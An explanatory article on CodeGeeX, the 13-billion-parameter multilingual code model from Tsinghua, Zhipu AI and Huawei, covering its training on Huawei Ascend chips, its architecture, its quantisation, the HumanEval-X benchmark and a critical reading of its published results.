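# CodeGeeX: the multilingual code models of Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI

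## What CodeGeeX is and who made it

CodeGeeX is an artificial intelligence model that writes code and translates it between programming languages. Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Chinese company Zhipu AI and the technology group Huawei built it and released it in September 2022. It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on code in 23 programming languages. Outside researchers could download it, unlike Codex, the best-known code model of the time. The team also published test results in five languages when most rivals had results only in Python. But people mostly remember CodeGeeX for being trained on 1,536 Ascend 910 processors, which Huawei designs, when most developers of large models used chips from the American companies NVIDIA and Google.

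The name now covers more than that one model. Real Python's *CodeGeeX*, an entry on a reference site for programmers, describes a family of code models together with a free assistant that programmers install in their editors, and recent versions of the assistant pass requests to Zhipu's general-purpose GLM models. The label "Ascend-trained" belongs to the first CodeGeeX. In THUDM's *CodeGeeX2* (2023), the Chinese notes to the second model, the makers contrast the two on exactly this point: they trained the first entirely on Ascend chips, and built the second on ChatGLM2, a chat model from Zhipu and Tsinghua. (THUDM is the Tsinghua group's account name on GitHub, the code-sharing site.)

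### How a code model works

A code model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or runs of spaces that it treats as single units. *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first model, gives the example of AllPrefixes, a short function written in the language Go. The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, cuts this name into "All", "Pref", "ix" and "es", then replaces each piece with its number in a fixed dictionary (1439, 36698, 844 and 274). The word "prefixes" in the comment above the function becomes "prefix" and "es", and "es" is again number 274. Because programmers indent their code, a run of four or eight spaces also gets its own number. The model receives only the resulting list of whole numbers.

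The model then puts those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. The parameters are the values it multiplies by and adds, and CodeGeeX has 13 billion of them. At two bytes each, they make a download of about 26 gigabytes, the size its makers state on the project's GitHub page, THUDM's *CodeGeeX*.

The parameters start out more or less random, and pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, gives them useful values. The model takes in a stretch of real code and outputs a probability for every token in the dictionary, as a guess at what comes next. The training program looks up the token that really does come next and computes a penalty, called the loss:

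loss = −log P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, Θ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far, xₙ₊₁ is the true next token and Θ stands for all the parameters. The loss is about 0.7 if the model gave the true token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program adds up these losses over many positions, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and repeats this on more code. CodeGeeX was trained this way on 850 billion tokens. The code already contains the right answer at every position, so nobody has to label the data by hand, and public code collections were enough to train on.

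Writing code uses the same prediction. Suppose a programmer types a comment asking for all the prefixes of a string (for "abc" these are "a", "ab" and "abc"), followed by the function header, the line that gives the function's name, inputs and result type. The model outputs probabilities for the next token. A small program picks one token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, so the body of the function grows token by token. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce several different programs, some of them wrong. This loop never runs the code to check whether it works. Translation works the same way, except that the starting text contains a finished function in one language and only a function header in another, and the model continues from there.

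CodeGeeX is an "open weights" model, the term for a model whose parameters anyone can download, under whatever licence applies. Other people can then run the model on their own machines, examine it and train it further. THUDM released CodeGeeX's program code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and its weights under a separate licence for research purposes, though people who wanted the weights had to apply and wait for an email with temporary links.

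### The code models of 2022

OpenAI set the precedent in 2021 with Codex, a 12-billion-parameter model that could solve introductory programming problems in Python. By 2022, Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a paid service that suggests code as a programmer types. Zheng and colleagues cite research by Albert Ziegler and others in which 88% of Copilot users felt more productive with it. OpenAI did not release Codex's weights, and DeepMind and Google likewise withheld those of AlphaCode and PaLM-Coder.

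Researchers who wanted a model they could inspect had to use other models. Salesforce had released CodeGen and Meta had released InCoder, both built for code. The research collective EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX, a general text model trained on a good deal of code. The table is based on the survey of the field by Zheng and colleagues, and its Codex entry is for the version in OpenAI's 2021 paper.

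| Model | Developer | Parameters | Programming languages in training | Open weights | Tested in several languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI | 12B | Python | no | no |
| AlphaCode | DeepMind | 41B | 12 | no | yes |
| PaLM-Coder | Google | 8B, 62B and 540B | several | no | yes |
| CodeGen-Multi | Salesforce | 6.1B and 16.1B | 6 | yes | no |
| InCoder | Meta | 1.3B and 6.7B | 28 | yes | no |
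| GPT-NeoX | EleutherAI | 20B | several | yes | no |
| CodeGeeX | Tsinghua, Zhipu, Huawei | 13B | 23 | yes | yes |

At least one open model on this list was larger than CodeGeeX, and InCoder covered more languages, with 28. Developers had trained the open models on many languages but checked the correctness of their output almost entirely in Python, usually on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 Python problems. Tsinghua University's launch post, *CodeGeeX* (2022), argues that nobody could tell from Python scores alone how good these models were at Java or Go. The team therefore wrote its own test, HumanEval-X, and published it with the model.

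### The makers and what each supplied

Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group developed CodeGeeX, Peng Cheng Laboratory supplied the computing power, and Zhipu AI and Huawei's MindSpore team gave technical support. The clearest description of these roles is in *CodeGeeX* (Zheng, 2022), a slide talk by Qinkai Zheng, the paper's lead author.

The Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG) is a laboratory in Tsinghua's computer science department. Jie Tang, a professor there, led the project. Tsinghua University credits Zheng, Xiao Xia and Xu Zou as lead contributors, and all three belonged to KEG.

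Zhipu AI is more closely tied to the university than the slides suggest. Tang and his Tsinghua colleague Juanzi Li founded the company in 2019, and according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026), they based it on KEG's research. Zheng worked for both the university and the company. "Technical support" also seems to understate the company's role, because the launch post lists Zhipu alongside Peng Cheng as a sponsor of computing, and the paper's acknowledgements mention a research fund from Zhipu. Since 2025 the company has called itself Z.ai outside China, and in January 2026 it listed its shares in Hong Kong. It still works on code, though its newest models carry the GLM name, including GLM-5.3, which TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) covers.

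By 2024 Zhipu and Tsinghua were presenting CodeGeeX as one branch of the GLM family. In *ChatGLM*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2024) count it among the open models that together drew more than 10 million downloads in 2023. In a slide talk titled *GLM*, Tang (2024) compares the family with OpenAI's products: ChatGLM with ChatGPT, the image generator CogView with DALL·E, and CodeGeeX with Codex. On the same slide, Tang concedes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had revealed a generation gap between OpenAI's research and his own side's. The first CodeGeeX, however, follows the next-token design of OpenAI's GPT models, whereas the original GLM design trains a model to fill in blanks in a text. CodeGeeX2 was the first version that the team built on a GLM model.

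Huawei's contribution came from the engineers behind its Ascend chips and MindSpore software. The launch post credits four of them, one of whom, Teng Su, also co-wrote the CodeGeeX paper. Su had earlier co-written the paper on PanGu-α, a large Chinese-language model that Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory trained on Ascend processors in 2021, so the team could draw on previous experience of training a large model on Huawei's hardware.

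Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, owned Pengcheng Cloud Brain II, the cluster used to train CodeGeeX. The CodeGeeX team had 192 of its nodes, each with eight Huawei Ascend processors. Three of the laboratory's staff are listed as contributors. A university group would have struggled to pay for two months on a cluster of this size, and the laboratory's sponsorship largely explains why the model exists and why it was trained on Huawei's chips.

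The paper's three team leads were Tang, Yuxiao Dong of KEG, and Zhilin Yang, who ran a separate group at Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. Tang had supervised Yang when Yang was an undergraduate. In March 2023, the month the paper came out, Yang co-founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and is now one of Zhipu's main Chinese competitors.

### Ascend 910 and MindSpore

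Training a model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these multiplications at a time, while an AI training chip does thousands at once. The Ascend 910 is Huawei's AI training chip, launched in 2019. MindSpore is the software framework that goes with it. Engineers describe a model in MindSpore, which translates the description into instructions for the chips. Its closest equivalent is PyTorch, which most researchers use with NVIDIA's chips.

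In 2022, the maturity of the software mattered as much as the chip. Thousands of users had spent years finding the faults in PyTorch, while Zheng and colleagues report "numerous unknown technical and engineering challenges" with Ascend and MindSpore, which they attribute to the newness of both. A model written for MindSpore also needs changes to run on NVIDIA hardware, so the team had to produce a second version in PyTorch for researchers elsewhere to use. The team needed that version too, because the servers behind its free programming assistant ran on NVIDIA A100 chips, according to Zheng. The claim that CodeGeeX used Chinese-designed hardware therefore applies to its training, not to the service most of its users encountered.

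### Release dates

Zheng dates the idea for the project to December 2021. The team spent the following months collecting data and adapting its code to MindSpore, and the main dates after that are these:

- **April to June 2022:** the team trains the model, from 18 April to 22 June.
- **September 2022:** Tsinghua announces CodeGeeX on the 19th, the free assistant opens to the public on the 20th, and the code and weights follow on the 30th.
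- **March 2023:** the paper appears on the preprint server arXiv.
- **July 2023:** the team releases CodeGeeX2, with about 6 billion parameters.
- **August 2023:** the team presents the paper at KDD, a leading data-mining conference, in Long Beach, California.
- **July 2024:** Zhipu releases CodeGeeX4-ALL-9B, with about 9 billion parameters.

Zhipu evidently had a working CodeGeeX3 by the spring of 2024 but did not publish its weights. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested it that spring in *NaturalCodeBench*, a paper from Zhipu and Tsinghua. They listed it among the proprietary models, with GPT-4 and Claude, and gave no parameter count. It solved 69.5% of the HumanEval problems, compared with about 23% for the first CodeGeeX. On the paper's own test, which draws on requests from real users, it scored 31.9%, compared with 52.8% for GPT-4.

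Zhipu may have kept some versions of the fourth generation closed as well, since the model card, *CodeGeeX4*, describes CodeGeeX4-ALL-9B as the open-source version of the CodeGeeX4 series. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *CodeGeeX* entry, the open version, too, has its own licence.

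## How the 13B model was built and trained on Ascend chips

### The training data

The team trained the first CodeGeeX on about 158 billion tokens of public code. Much of it came from the Pile, an open collection of text and code that includes GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users give stars to projects they like), and from CodeParrot, a public set of Python files. The team also downloaded Python, Java and C++ code directly from GitHub, taking only projects that had at least one star, were no larger than 10 MB and were not already in the other collections.

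Zheng and colleagues removed any of these extra files that a program had generated automatically, that averaged more than 100 characters a line, or in which letters made up less than 40% of the text. They also removed files smaller than 1 KB or larger than 100 KB. They presumably chose the line-length and letter thresholds because very long lines usually mean compressed code and a file with few letters is probably a table of numbers.

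The resulting training data covers 23 languages very unevenly. C++ makes up 28.5% of the tokens, Python 26.7% and Java 16.0%, so the three languages that the team added extra data for account for 71% of the total. Go has 4.7% and Rust 0.3%. Fourteen of the 23 languages have less than 1% each and about 4% between them. C#, one of the most widely used languages in business software, has only 22 million tokens, fewer than Fortran or Pascal. The model therefore had little chance to learn some of these languages.

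The team cut the data into segments of equal length and began each one with a comment naming its language, such as "# language: Python" or "// language: Go". Short stretches of C, C++ and Java can look alike, so the comment identifies the language before the code begins. Users can add the same comment to a request to choose the output language.

The team reused the tokenizer from GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 text model. Its dictionary comes from byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Zheng and colleagues tokenize code like ordinary text because it is full of comments and programmers build names out of real words. They added tokens for runs of spaces, since long runs are rare in prose. The final dictionary has 52,224 entries.

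### The network

CodeGeeX is a transformer, like GPT-3 and Codex. The network first looks up each token in a table to get a list of 5,120 numbers. It then adds a second list of the same length, which it looks up in another table by the token's position. The position table has 2,048 rows, so the model can take in at most 2,048 tokens at once, or very roughly 200 lines of code.

Thirty-nine layers with the same structure then update these lists. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which expands each token's list separately to 20,480 numbers and shrinks it back to 5,120. The attention step multiplies each list by three grids of parameters to produce a query, a key and a value. It scores a token's query against the keys of that token and all earlier ones, converts the scores into weights that add up to one (softmax), and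 uses the weights to average the values. Each layer runs 40 of these comparisons in parallel.

The top of the network is less usual. In most GPT-style models, the last layer's output for the latest token serves directly as the basis for predicting the next one. CodeGeeX has an additional query layer, which the team took from PanGu-α, the Chinese-language model trained on Ascend chips in 2021. Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *PanGu-α*, define this layer by changing one input to the attention step:

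ordinary layer: scores = (H W_q)(H W_k)ᵀ

query layer: scores = (p W_q)(H W_k)ᵀ

H is the output of the layer below, W_q and W_k are the weight matrices for queries and keys, and p is a learned vector for the next position in the text. The query therefore contains information only about the position the model has to fill, not about any token. The model multiplies the layer's output by the input token embedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

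Zheng's team seems to have borrowed more than this one layer from PanGu-α. The 13-billion-parameter version of PanGu-α has 40 layers, a feed-forward width of 20,480 and 40 attention heads, and it represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. CodeGeeX has the same dimensions if one counts the query layer as its fortieth, as the team apparently did in the launch post, which describes a 40-layer model. Reusing dimensions that already ran on MindSpore presumably saved a good deal of work. The team doubled the context length from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens and trained CodeGeeX on 850 billion tokens, about ten times the 88 billion implied by PanGu-α's 13B settings (84,000 steps of 1,024 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long).

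These dimensions also make it possible to check the "13 billion". With lists of length h, the attention step has four grids of h × h parameters, and the feed-forward step has two of h × 4h, which makes 12h² per layer:

12 × 5,120² × 40 ≈ 12.6 billion

The token and position tables add about 0.3 billion, for a total of 12.9 billion.

In training, the network predicts the next token at every position of a sequence in a single pass, which is possible because no position can use information from later ones. One pass over a full sequence of 2,048 tokens therefore yields 2,047 penalties.

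### Dividing the work among 1,536 chips

Each Ascend 910 in the cluster had 32 GB of memory. The model's parameters alone would just fit, but training needs much more memory. Each parameter also has a gradient, which indicates how changing that parameter would affect the loss, and Adam, the update rule the team used, keeps two running averages per parameter.

The team therefore split the model across eight chips and ran 192 such copies at once. Within a copy, each chip holds a slice of every large weight matrix, and the eight chips exchange partial results at each layer (model parallelism). The 192 copies process different sequences and then combine their gradients so that they all make the same update (data parallelism). Each copy processes 16 sequences per training step, for a total of 3,072.

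Each server in the cluster held eight chips, so every copy of the model fitted inside one server. Zeng and colleagues explain in their PanGu-α report that this arrangement makes sense because chips in the same server can exchange data faster than chips in different ones. Model parallelism needs that speed because the chips must wait for each other's results, whereas much of the gradient exchange between servers can overlap with other computation.

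A technique called ZeRO-2 saved more memory by dividing the Adam averages and gradients among the 192 copies. In plain data parallelism, every copy would store identical averages.

The team stored the parameters in FP16, a 16-bit number format. FP16 takes half the memory of 32-bit FP32, but it cannot represent numbers above 65,504 and rounds very small ones to zero. The team kept FP32 for softmax and for layer normalisation, which rescales each list of numbers to a standard spread, because both can easily produce numbers outside FP16's range. The team also multiplied the loss by an adjustable factor to keep small gradients from being rounded to zero.

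This seems to have worked, since Zheng and colleagues report that the loss kept falling throughout the two months. The same Tsinghua laboratory had more trouble with GLM-130B, a text model ten times larger that it was training in FP16 on NVIDIA chips that spring. Zeng, Liu and colleagues report in *GLM-130B* (2022) that the loss repeatedly jumped during that run, and they spent months looking for the causes.

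### Speeding up the software

According to Zheng, one Ascend 910 initially reached 16.7% of the training efficiency of an NVIDIA A100, the standard chip for large models at the time. He attributes much of the gap to element-wise operations, which do something simple to each number in a list, such as adding a constant. A transformer contains a great many of them. They involve little arithmetic, so a chip typically spends most of the time moving numbers to and from memory.

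Working with Huawei's MindSpore engineers, the team addressed this with kernel fusion, which joins several operations into one program on the chip. An unfused version might add a constant to a list, write the result to memory, read it back and then normalise it. The fused version does both operations without the write and read in between. The team fused several such combinations and rewrote layer normalisation to use more than one of the chip's cores.

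MindSpore compiles a model into a fixed plan of operations before training starts. Auto Tune, a tool in Huawei's software, searched for the fastest way to split the model's large matrix multiplications into blocks that suit the chip.

The third change was to the activation function, a small formula inside the feed-forward step. GPT models commonly use one called GELU, and the team replaced it with an approximation, FastGELU, that runs more efficiently on the Ascend 910. The documentation of MindSpore defines it as:

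FastGELU(x) = x / (1 + exp(−1.702|x|)) × exp(0.851(x − |x|))

Neither exponent can be positive, so neither exponential can exceed 1, which is useful because FP16 overflows easily. The CodeGeeX paper puts the second exponential in the denominator, which is almost certainly a misprint. For x = −1, MindSpore's version gives −0.15, close to the true GELU value of −0.16, while the paper's formula gives −0.97.

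According to Zheng, these changes raised each chip's efficiency from 16.7% to 43% of an A100's. Pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different groups of chips, later raised it to 65%, but the team did not use it for CodeGeeX.

### Throughput and the calendar

Zheng and colleagues also published the speed of the whole cluster. Before the changes, a step of 2,048 sequences took 15 seconds. Afterwards, a step of 3,072 sequences took 10 seconds. Each sequence has 2,048 tokens, so the daily totals are:

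before: 2,048 × 2,048 tokens ÷ 15 s × 86,400 s ≈ 24.2 billion tokens

after: 3,072 × 2,048 tokens ÷ 10 s × 86,400 s ≈ 54.3 billion tokens

The new rate is 2.24 times the old one, a gain of 124%. The paper describes throughput as "improved by 224%", which confuses the ratio with the gain. It also mentions a threefold improvement per processor, but the number of processors was 1,536 both times, so throughput per processor must also have risen to 2.24 times the old rate.

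The length of the training run is more puzzling. Training on 850 billion tokens took 65 days, from 18 April to 22 June, an average of 13 billion a day. At the optimised rate of 54.3 billion a day, the team could have finished in 16 days, and even the unoptimised software would have needed only 35.

This is probably partly because the fast settings came late. At 3,072 sequences per step, the run's 213,000 steps would have processed 1.34 trillion tokens. The actual total implies an average of about 1,950 sequences per step, a little below the older batch size of 2,048, so most of the training probably used that size or a smaller one. This inference fits the authors' remark that they worked on efficiency over the course of training.

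Slow steps explain only part of the training time. At 15 seconds each, 213,000 steps take 37 days, which leaves four weeks unaccounted for. Zheng and colleagues give no breakdown. Hardware failures, restarts and debugging are the obvious possible causes, and the GLM-130B run failed many times because of faulty hardware. The CodeGeeX team may also have had fewer chips for part of the period.

### How much of the chips' speed the run used

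Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated arithmetic speed that a training run actually uses. To estimate it, one needs the number of arithmetic operations in the run. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) has the usual rule for making predictions: two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also has a backward pass, which works out the gradients. Chen, Li and Li (2024), in lecture slides from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, count this as twice the work of the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

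6 × 13 billion × 850 billion ≈ 6.6 × 10²²

Averaged over 1,536 chips and 65 days, this is about 7.7 trillion operations per second per chip, compared with about 32 trillion at the best rate. Huawei (2019) rated the Ascend 910 at 256 trillion FP16 operations per second when it launched the chip. The chips therefore ran at about an eighth of their rated speed at the best rate, and at 3% on average over the whole run. The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, but these would add only about 7% to the operations.

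GLM-130B is a good comparison because the two projects shared a laboratory and two team leads (Tang and Dong), and overlapped for much of spring 2022. Zeng and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with 768 A100s between 6 May and 3 July 2022, and reported 32.5% utilisation. NVIDIA rates the A100 at 312 trillion FP16 operations per second. The calendar average for GLM-130B in the table uses the same six-operation rule.

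| Run | Trillion operations per second per chip | Share of rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGeeX, before optimisation | 14 | 6% |
| CodeGeeX, after optimisation | 32 | 12% |
| CodeGeeX, average over 65 days | 7.7 | 3% |
| GLM-130B, reported rate | 101 | 32.5% |
| GLM-130B, average over 58 days | 81 | 26% |

On average, each A100 did more than ten times as much useful work as each Ascend 910, although its rated speed is only about 20% higher. The GLM-130B cluster, with half as many chips, could have done all of CodeGeeX's arithmetic in about 12 days at its average pace. The comparison somewhat favors the A100s, because GLM-130B is the larger model, and larger models involve larger multiplications, which tend to keep a chip busier. But model size does not explain why CodeGeeX averaged only a quarter of its own best rate, while GLM-130B averaged four fifths of its reported one. The team got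 much less out of the Ascend chips in 2022 than they were capable of, partly because the software was immature and partly because of whatever slowed or stopped the run for weeks.

### Running the model on NVIDIA chips

After training, the team benchmarked the PyTorch version of the model on 40 GB A100s. The published code also runs on a single Ascend 910, but few outside researchers had one.

Few had an A100 either. In FP16 the model needs 26.9 GB to produce a short output, too much for the RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card with 24 GB. In December 2022 Zheng's team released code that shrinks the model by quantisation, which stores each parameter as a whole number of 8 bits (INT8) in place of a 16-bit fraction. The rounding formula is:

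W_q = Round(W / λ), where λ = max|W| / 127

W is a grid of parameters, and λ is the step between neighbouring values that the 8-bit version can represent. If the largest parameter in a grid is 0.508, λ is 0.004, and a parameter of 0.1234 becomes 30.85, which rounds to 31. When the program needs that parameter, it multiplies 31 by 0.004 and gets 0.124. Rounding changes no parameter by more than half a step. However, a single unusually large parameter widens the step for the entire grid, so all the others lose precision.

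The quantised CodeGeeX scored only slightly lower on the team's coding tests. Its memory use fell from 26.9 GB to 14.7 GB, low enough for the model to run on one RTX 3090. The drop was slightly less than half because the team quantised only the large weight matrices, and the program also needs working memory.

Quantisation alone made the model slower. On an A100, the time to generate 128 tokens rose from 3.7 to 9.4 seconds in plain PyTorch, probably because the program had to convert the parameters back to FP16 before each multiplication. The team then moved the model to FasterTransformer, NVIDIA's library for fast generation, and wrote a routine to multiply 8-bit parameters by 16-bit inputs, which cut the time to 1.6 seconds. In the conference version of the paper, Zheng and colleagues also report that the model, trained on 1,536 Huawei processors, took 2.25 seconds on a single RTX 3090,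 an NVIDIA gaming card. That is about 18 milliseconds per token, a comfortable speed for generating code.

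## HumanEval-X, the test results and the free plug-ins

### Why the team wrote its own test

In 2022 most tests that covered several programming languages compared the text of a model's output with a reference answer. CodeXGLUE and XLCoST, for example, used BLEU, which counts the short word sequences the two texts share, or CodeBLEU, a version adapted to code. Neither measure involves running the program, and according to the launch post both are poor indicators of correctness. To find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, CodeGeeX wrote a loop in Java and a function that calls itself in JavaScript. Both methods work, but two such solutions in the same language would share little text, so a correct answer could score badly if the reference used the other method. Changing a single symbol can also break a program while barely lowering its score.

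Tests that ran the code, such as HumanEval and MBPP (a larger set of simple Python problems), covered only Python. One exception, *MultiPL-E* (2022), appeared a month before the CodeGeeX launch. It introduced small compilers that automatically convert HumanEval and MBPP into 18 other languages. Zheng's team did the conversion by hand, for fewer languages.

Each HumanEval problem consists of a function header, a description with examples, a reference solution and a set of tests. The team rewrote all four parts of the 164 problems in C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. With the Python originals, this makes 820 problems with solutions. The launch post credits five people at Tsinghua and Zhipu with "data annotations", presumably this work.

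Much of the rewriting was routine, such as changing function names to each language's usual style. The tests needed more thought, because the same operation can give different results in different languages. Python's function for writing a number in binary puts "0b" in front of the digits and Java's does not, so the team removed the prefix from the Java tests. Python also rounds halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2, while many other languages round it to 3, as most people would expect. The team changed the expected answers to match each language. Automatic conversion can miss such differences. *SwiftEval* (2025) describes a benchmark task in Swift whose tests still use Python's rounding.

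HumanEval-X tests code translation as well as code generation from the header and description. The team left the description out of the translation task because a model could use it to solve the problem from scratch and ignore the given solution.

### How pass@k works

Because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next, Zheng and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, or 164,000 for one pass through the benchmark, and ran the tests on each. They reported the results as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes all the tests. For a single problem the estimate is:

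pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of programs generated, c is the number that pass, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain no correct one. If 20 of 200 programs pass:

pass@1 = 1 − 180/200 = 10%

pass@10 = 1 − C(180, 10) / C(200, 10) ≈ 66%

The benchmark score is the average over all problems. A problem that the model solves only once in 200 tries has a pass@1 of 0.5% but a pass@100 of 50%, so rare successes raise pass@100 a lot. That is reasonable if something can pick out the one good program, as the tests do here. Pass@1 is much closer to the situation of a programmer looking at a single suggestion.

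The best settings also depend on k. The team used a low "temperature" for pass@1, making the model favour its most probable tokens, and a high one for pass@10 and pass@100, making the attempts more varied.

### Writing code from a description

Zheng and colleagues compared CodeGeeX with five open models. It clearly beat four of them, including the larger GPT-NeoX. The closest rival was Salesforce's CodeGen-Multi-16B.

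| Language | CodeGeeX pass@1 | CodeGen-Multi-16B pass@1 | CodeGeeX pass@100 | CodeGen-Multi-16B pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 22.89% | 19.22% | 60.92% | 55.17% |
| C++ | 17.06% | 18.05% | 51.00% | 50.90% |
| Java | 20.04% | 14.95% | 58.42% | 60.62% |
| JavaScript | 17.59% | 18.40% | 56.33% | 56.48% |
| Go | 14.43% | 13.03% | 47.14% | 48.77% |
| Average | 18.40% | 16.73% | 54.76% | 54.39% |

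The paper concludes that CodeGeeX "consistently outperforms" open multilingual models of its size. This overstates its advantage over CodeGen. At pass@100, CodeGeeX leads by an average of 0.37 points, about three problems out of 820, and CodeGen scores higher in three of the five languages. Without Python, CodeGen would lead by about one point on average. CodeGeeX does better at pass@1, where it leads in three languages and stays ahead on average even without Python. It also has 3 billion fewer parameters than CodeGen, so matching it was a respectable result in 2022.

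The comparison was also slightly uneven. For pass@10 and pass@100 in Go and JavaScript, the team sampled from CodeGeeX with a stricter cut-off for improbable tokens and used the standard setting for the other models. This cannot have helped CodeGeeX much, since CodeGen still had the best pass@100 score in both languages.

Models that specialised in Python scored well above the multilingual models on the Python problems. Codex scored 28.81% at pass@1, compared with 22.89% for CodeGeeX. CodeGen-Mono, which had extra Python training, reached 29.28%, about ten points more than CodeGen-Multi. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model needs more parameters to master several languages at once. They point out that programmers who know one language find the next one easier, whereas the model seemed to have to store each language separately.

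Most failed programs ran but gave a wrong answer, except in Go. The Go compiler rejects any program that declares a variable or imports a library without using it, so many Go programs with sound logic never ran.

### Translating between languages

The five languages allow translation in 20 directions. For this task the team also tested a version of CodeGeeX fine-tuned on translation examples from XLCoST and, because XLCoST has no Go, on a small amount of Go code. This version had the highest pass@100 in 11 directions, CodeGen-Multi-16B in seven and Meta's InCoder in two.

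The 11 wins say little about CodeGeeX as a model, since neither CodeGen nor InCoder had any such training. The original CodeGeeX is the fair comparison, and it beats CodeGen in only six directions. It beats InCoder, which has half as many parameters, in only five. Averaging the published pass@100 scores by target language gives this picture:

| Translating into | InCoder-6.7B | CodeGen-Multi-16B | CodeGeeX | CodeGeeX, fine-tuned |
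|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 74.3% | 74.5% | 75.4% | 91.3% |
| C++ | 64.5% | 62.2% | 64.1% | 68.4% |
| Java | 67.7% | 76.5% | 63.6% | 79.7% |
| JavaScript | 80.9% | 78.9% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| Go | 54.5% | 64.5% | 38.2% | 49.6% |
| All 20 directions | 68.4% | 71.3% | 63.0% | 72.5% |

Without fine-tuning, CodeGeeX comes last of the three models. Fine-tuning added about 16 points in Python and Java but nothing in JavaScript. After fine-tuning, CodeGeeX leads CodeGen by only about one point overall, and CodeGen would probably also gain from the same training.

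CodeGeeX is again weakest in Go. Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations, the strict compiler and the small share of Go in the training data. Both probably matter, but they do not explain why CodeGeeX did worse than other models tested with the same compiler. InCoder was trained on far less code overall, with a smaller proportion of Go among the five languages, yet it translated into Go better than either version of CodeGeeX. More surprisingly, the original CodeGeeX solved more Go problems from a description (47.1%) than from a working solution in another language (38.2%), perhaps because the code in the prompt led it to use the wrong syntax.

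The team also noticed that when translation from language A to language B goes well, translation from B to A tends to go badly. For example, the fine-tuned model translates Go into Python with a pass@100 of 93.57%, but Python into Go with only 46.37%. The team takes this as a sign that the models lack a high-level understanding that connects languages.

The correlation is weak evidence for this, though it may be true. If a model's score depended only on how well it writes the target language, the two scores of a pair would still be negatively correlated, because their targets always differ and an easy target in one direction would tend to go with a harder one in the other. With five languages, the correlation would be −0.25. The fine-tuned model's published pass@100 scores give about −0.36, which is not much stronger. Most of the pattern could therefore come from the model writing Python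 well and Go badly.

### Spreading attempts over several languages

CodeGeeX sometimes solved a problem in one language and failed in another, and Zheng's team found a way to use this. If the aim is to solve a problem in any language at all, 100 attempts need not all be in the same one. The estimate multiplies the chances of failure in each language:

pass@k = 1 − [C(n − c₁, k₁) / C(n, k₁)] × … × [C(n − c₅, k₅) / C(n, k₅)]

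The numbers of attempts k₁ to k₅ add up to 100, and c₁ to c₅ are the numbers of correct programs among the 200 generated in each language. If the model never solves a problem in Python but solves it in Java 10% of the time, 100 Python attempts will all fail, while 20 Java attempts have about an 89% chance of including at least one correct program.

With all 100 attempts in Python, its best language, CodeGeeX solved 60.92% of the problems. Splitting the attempts evenly, with 20 in each language, raised this to 62.41%. Splitting them roughly by each language's share of the training data (32 in Python, 33 in C++, 20 in Java, 9 in JavaScript and 6 in Go) raised it to 62.95%, a gain of about three problems out of 164 over Python alone. The other models gained between roughly one and three points from the weighted split, so the effect seems general, though small. Its practical use is limited, because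 a programmer who needs a Python function may have no use for a correct one in C++.

### Independent scores and the later life of HumanEval-X

The first notable outside comparison came in May 2023, when *StarCoder* (2023), the paper on an open code model with 15.5 billion parameters, listed CodeGeeX at 22.9% on HumanEval and 24.4% on MBPP. These figures are identical to the makers' own and may have been copied. The paper's C++ result is more informative because it uses the MultiPL-E version of the problems. CodeGeeX scored 16.87%, very close to the 17.06% that its makers reported on HumanEval-X. CodeGen-Multi-16B scored 21.00%, which widens its lead over CodeGeeX in C++. In C#, which made up very little of CodeGeeX's training data, the two were almost level at about 8%. The StarCoder model scored 33.6% in Python and 31.55% in C++, so CodeGeeX had lost its place among the best open code models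 within eight months of its release.

HumanEval-X lasted longer than the CodeGeeX model. In *OctoPack* (2023), Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues, including Qinkai Zheng, built HumanEvalPack on HumanEval and HumanEval-X. They added Rust as a sixth language and two new tasks. The model has to repair a function with a bug inserted by hand in one, and explain a function in words and then rebuild the code from its own explanation in the other. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) used HumanEval-X as a standard multilingual test, and *MATCH* (2025) still drew on its reference solutions. MultiPL-E covers more languages, however, and according to *SwiftEval* it is the basis of the most popular multilingual leaderboard. Even HumanEval-X++, a direct extension in *Bootstrapping Niche Multilingual Code Translation via Reinforcement Learning with Execution-Based Verifiable Supervision* (2026), relies on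 automatic conversion to reach more languages.

Despite careful rewriting, HumanEval-X inherited the faults of HumanEval, including its small number of tests, fewer than eight per problem on average. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) converted a set of more than 700 tests per problem into C++, Java and JavaScript. They had to change between 30 and 50 of HumanEval-X's reference solutions in each language, roughly a fifth to a third of the total, because these failed on unusual inputs or ran too slowly.

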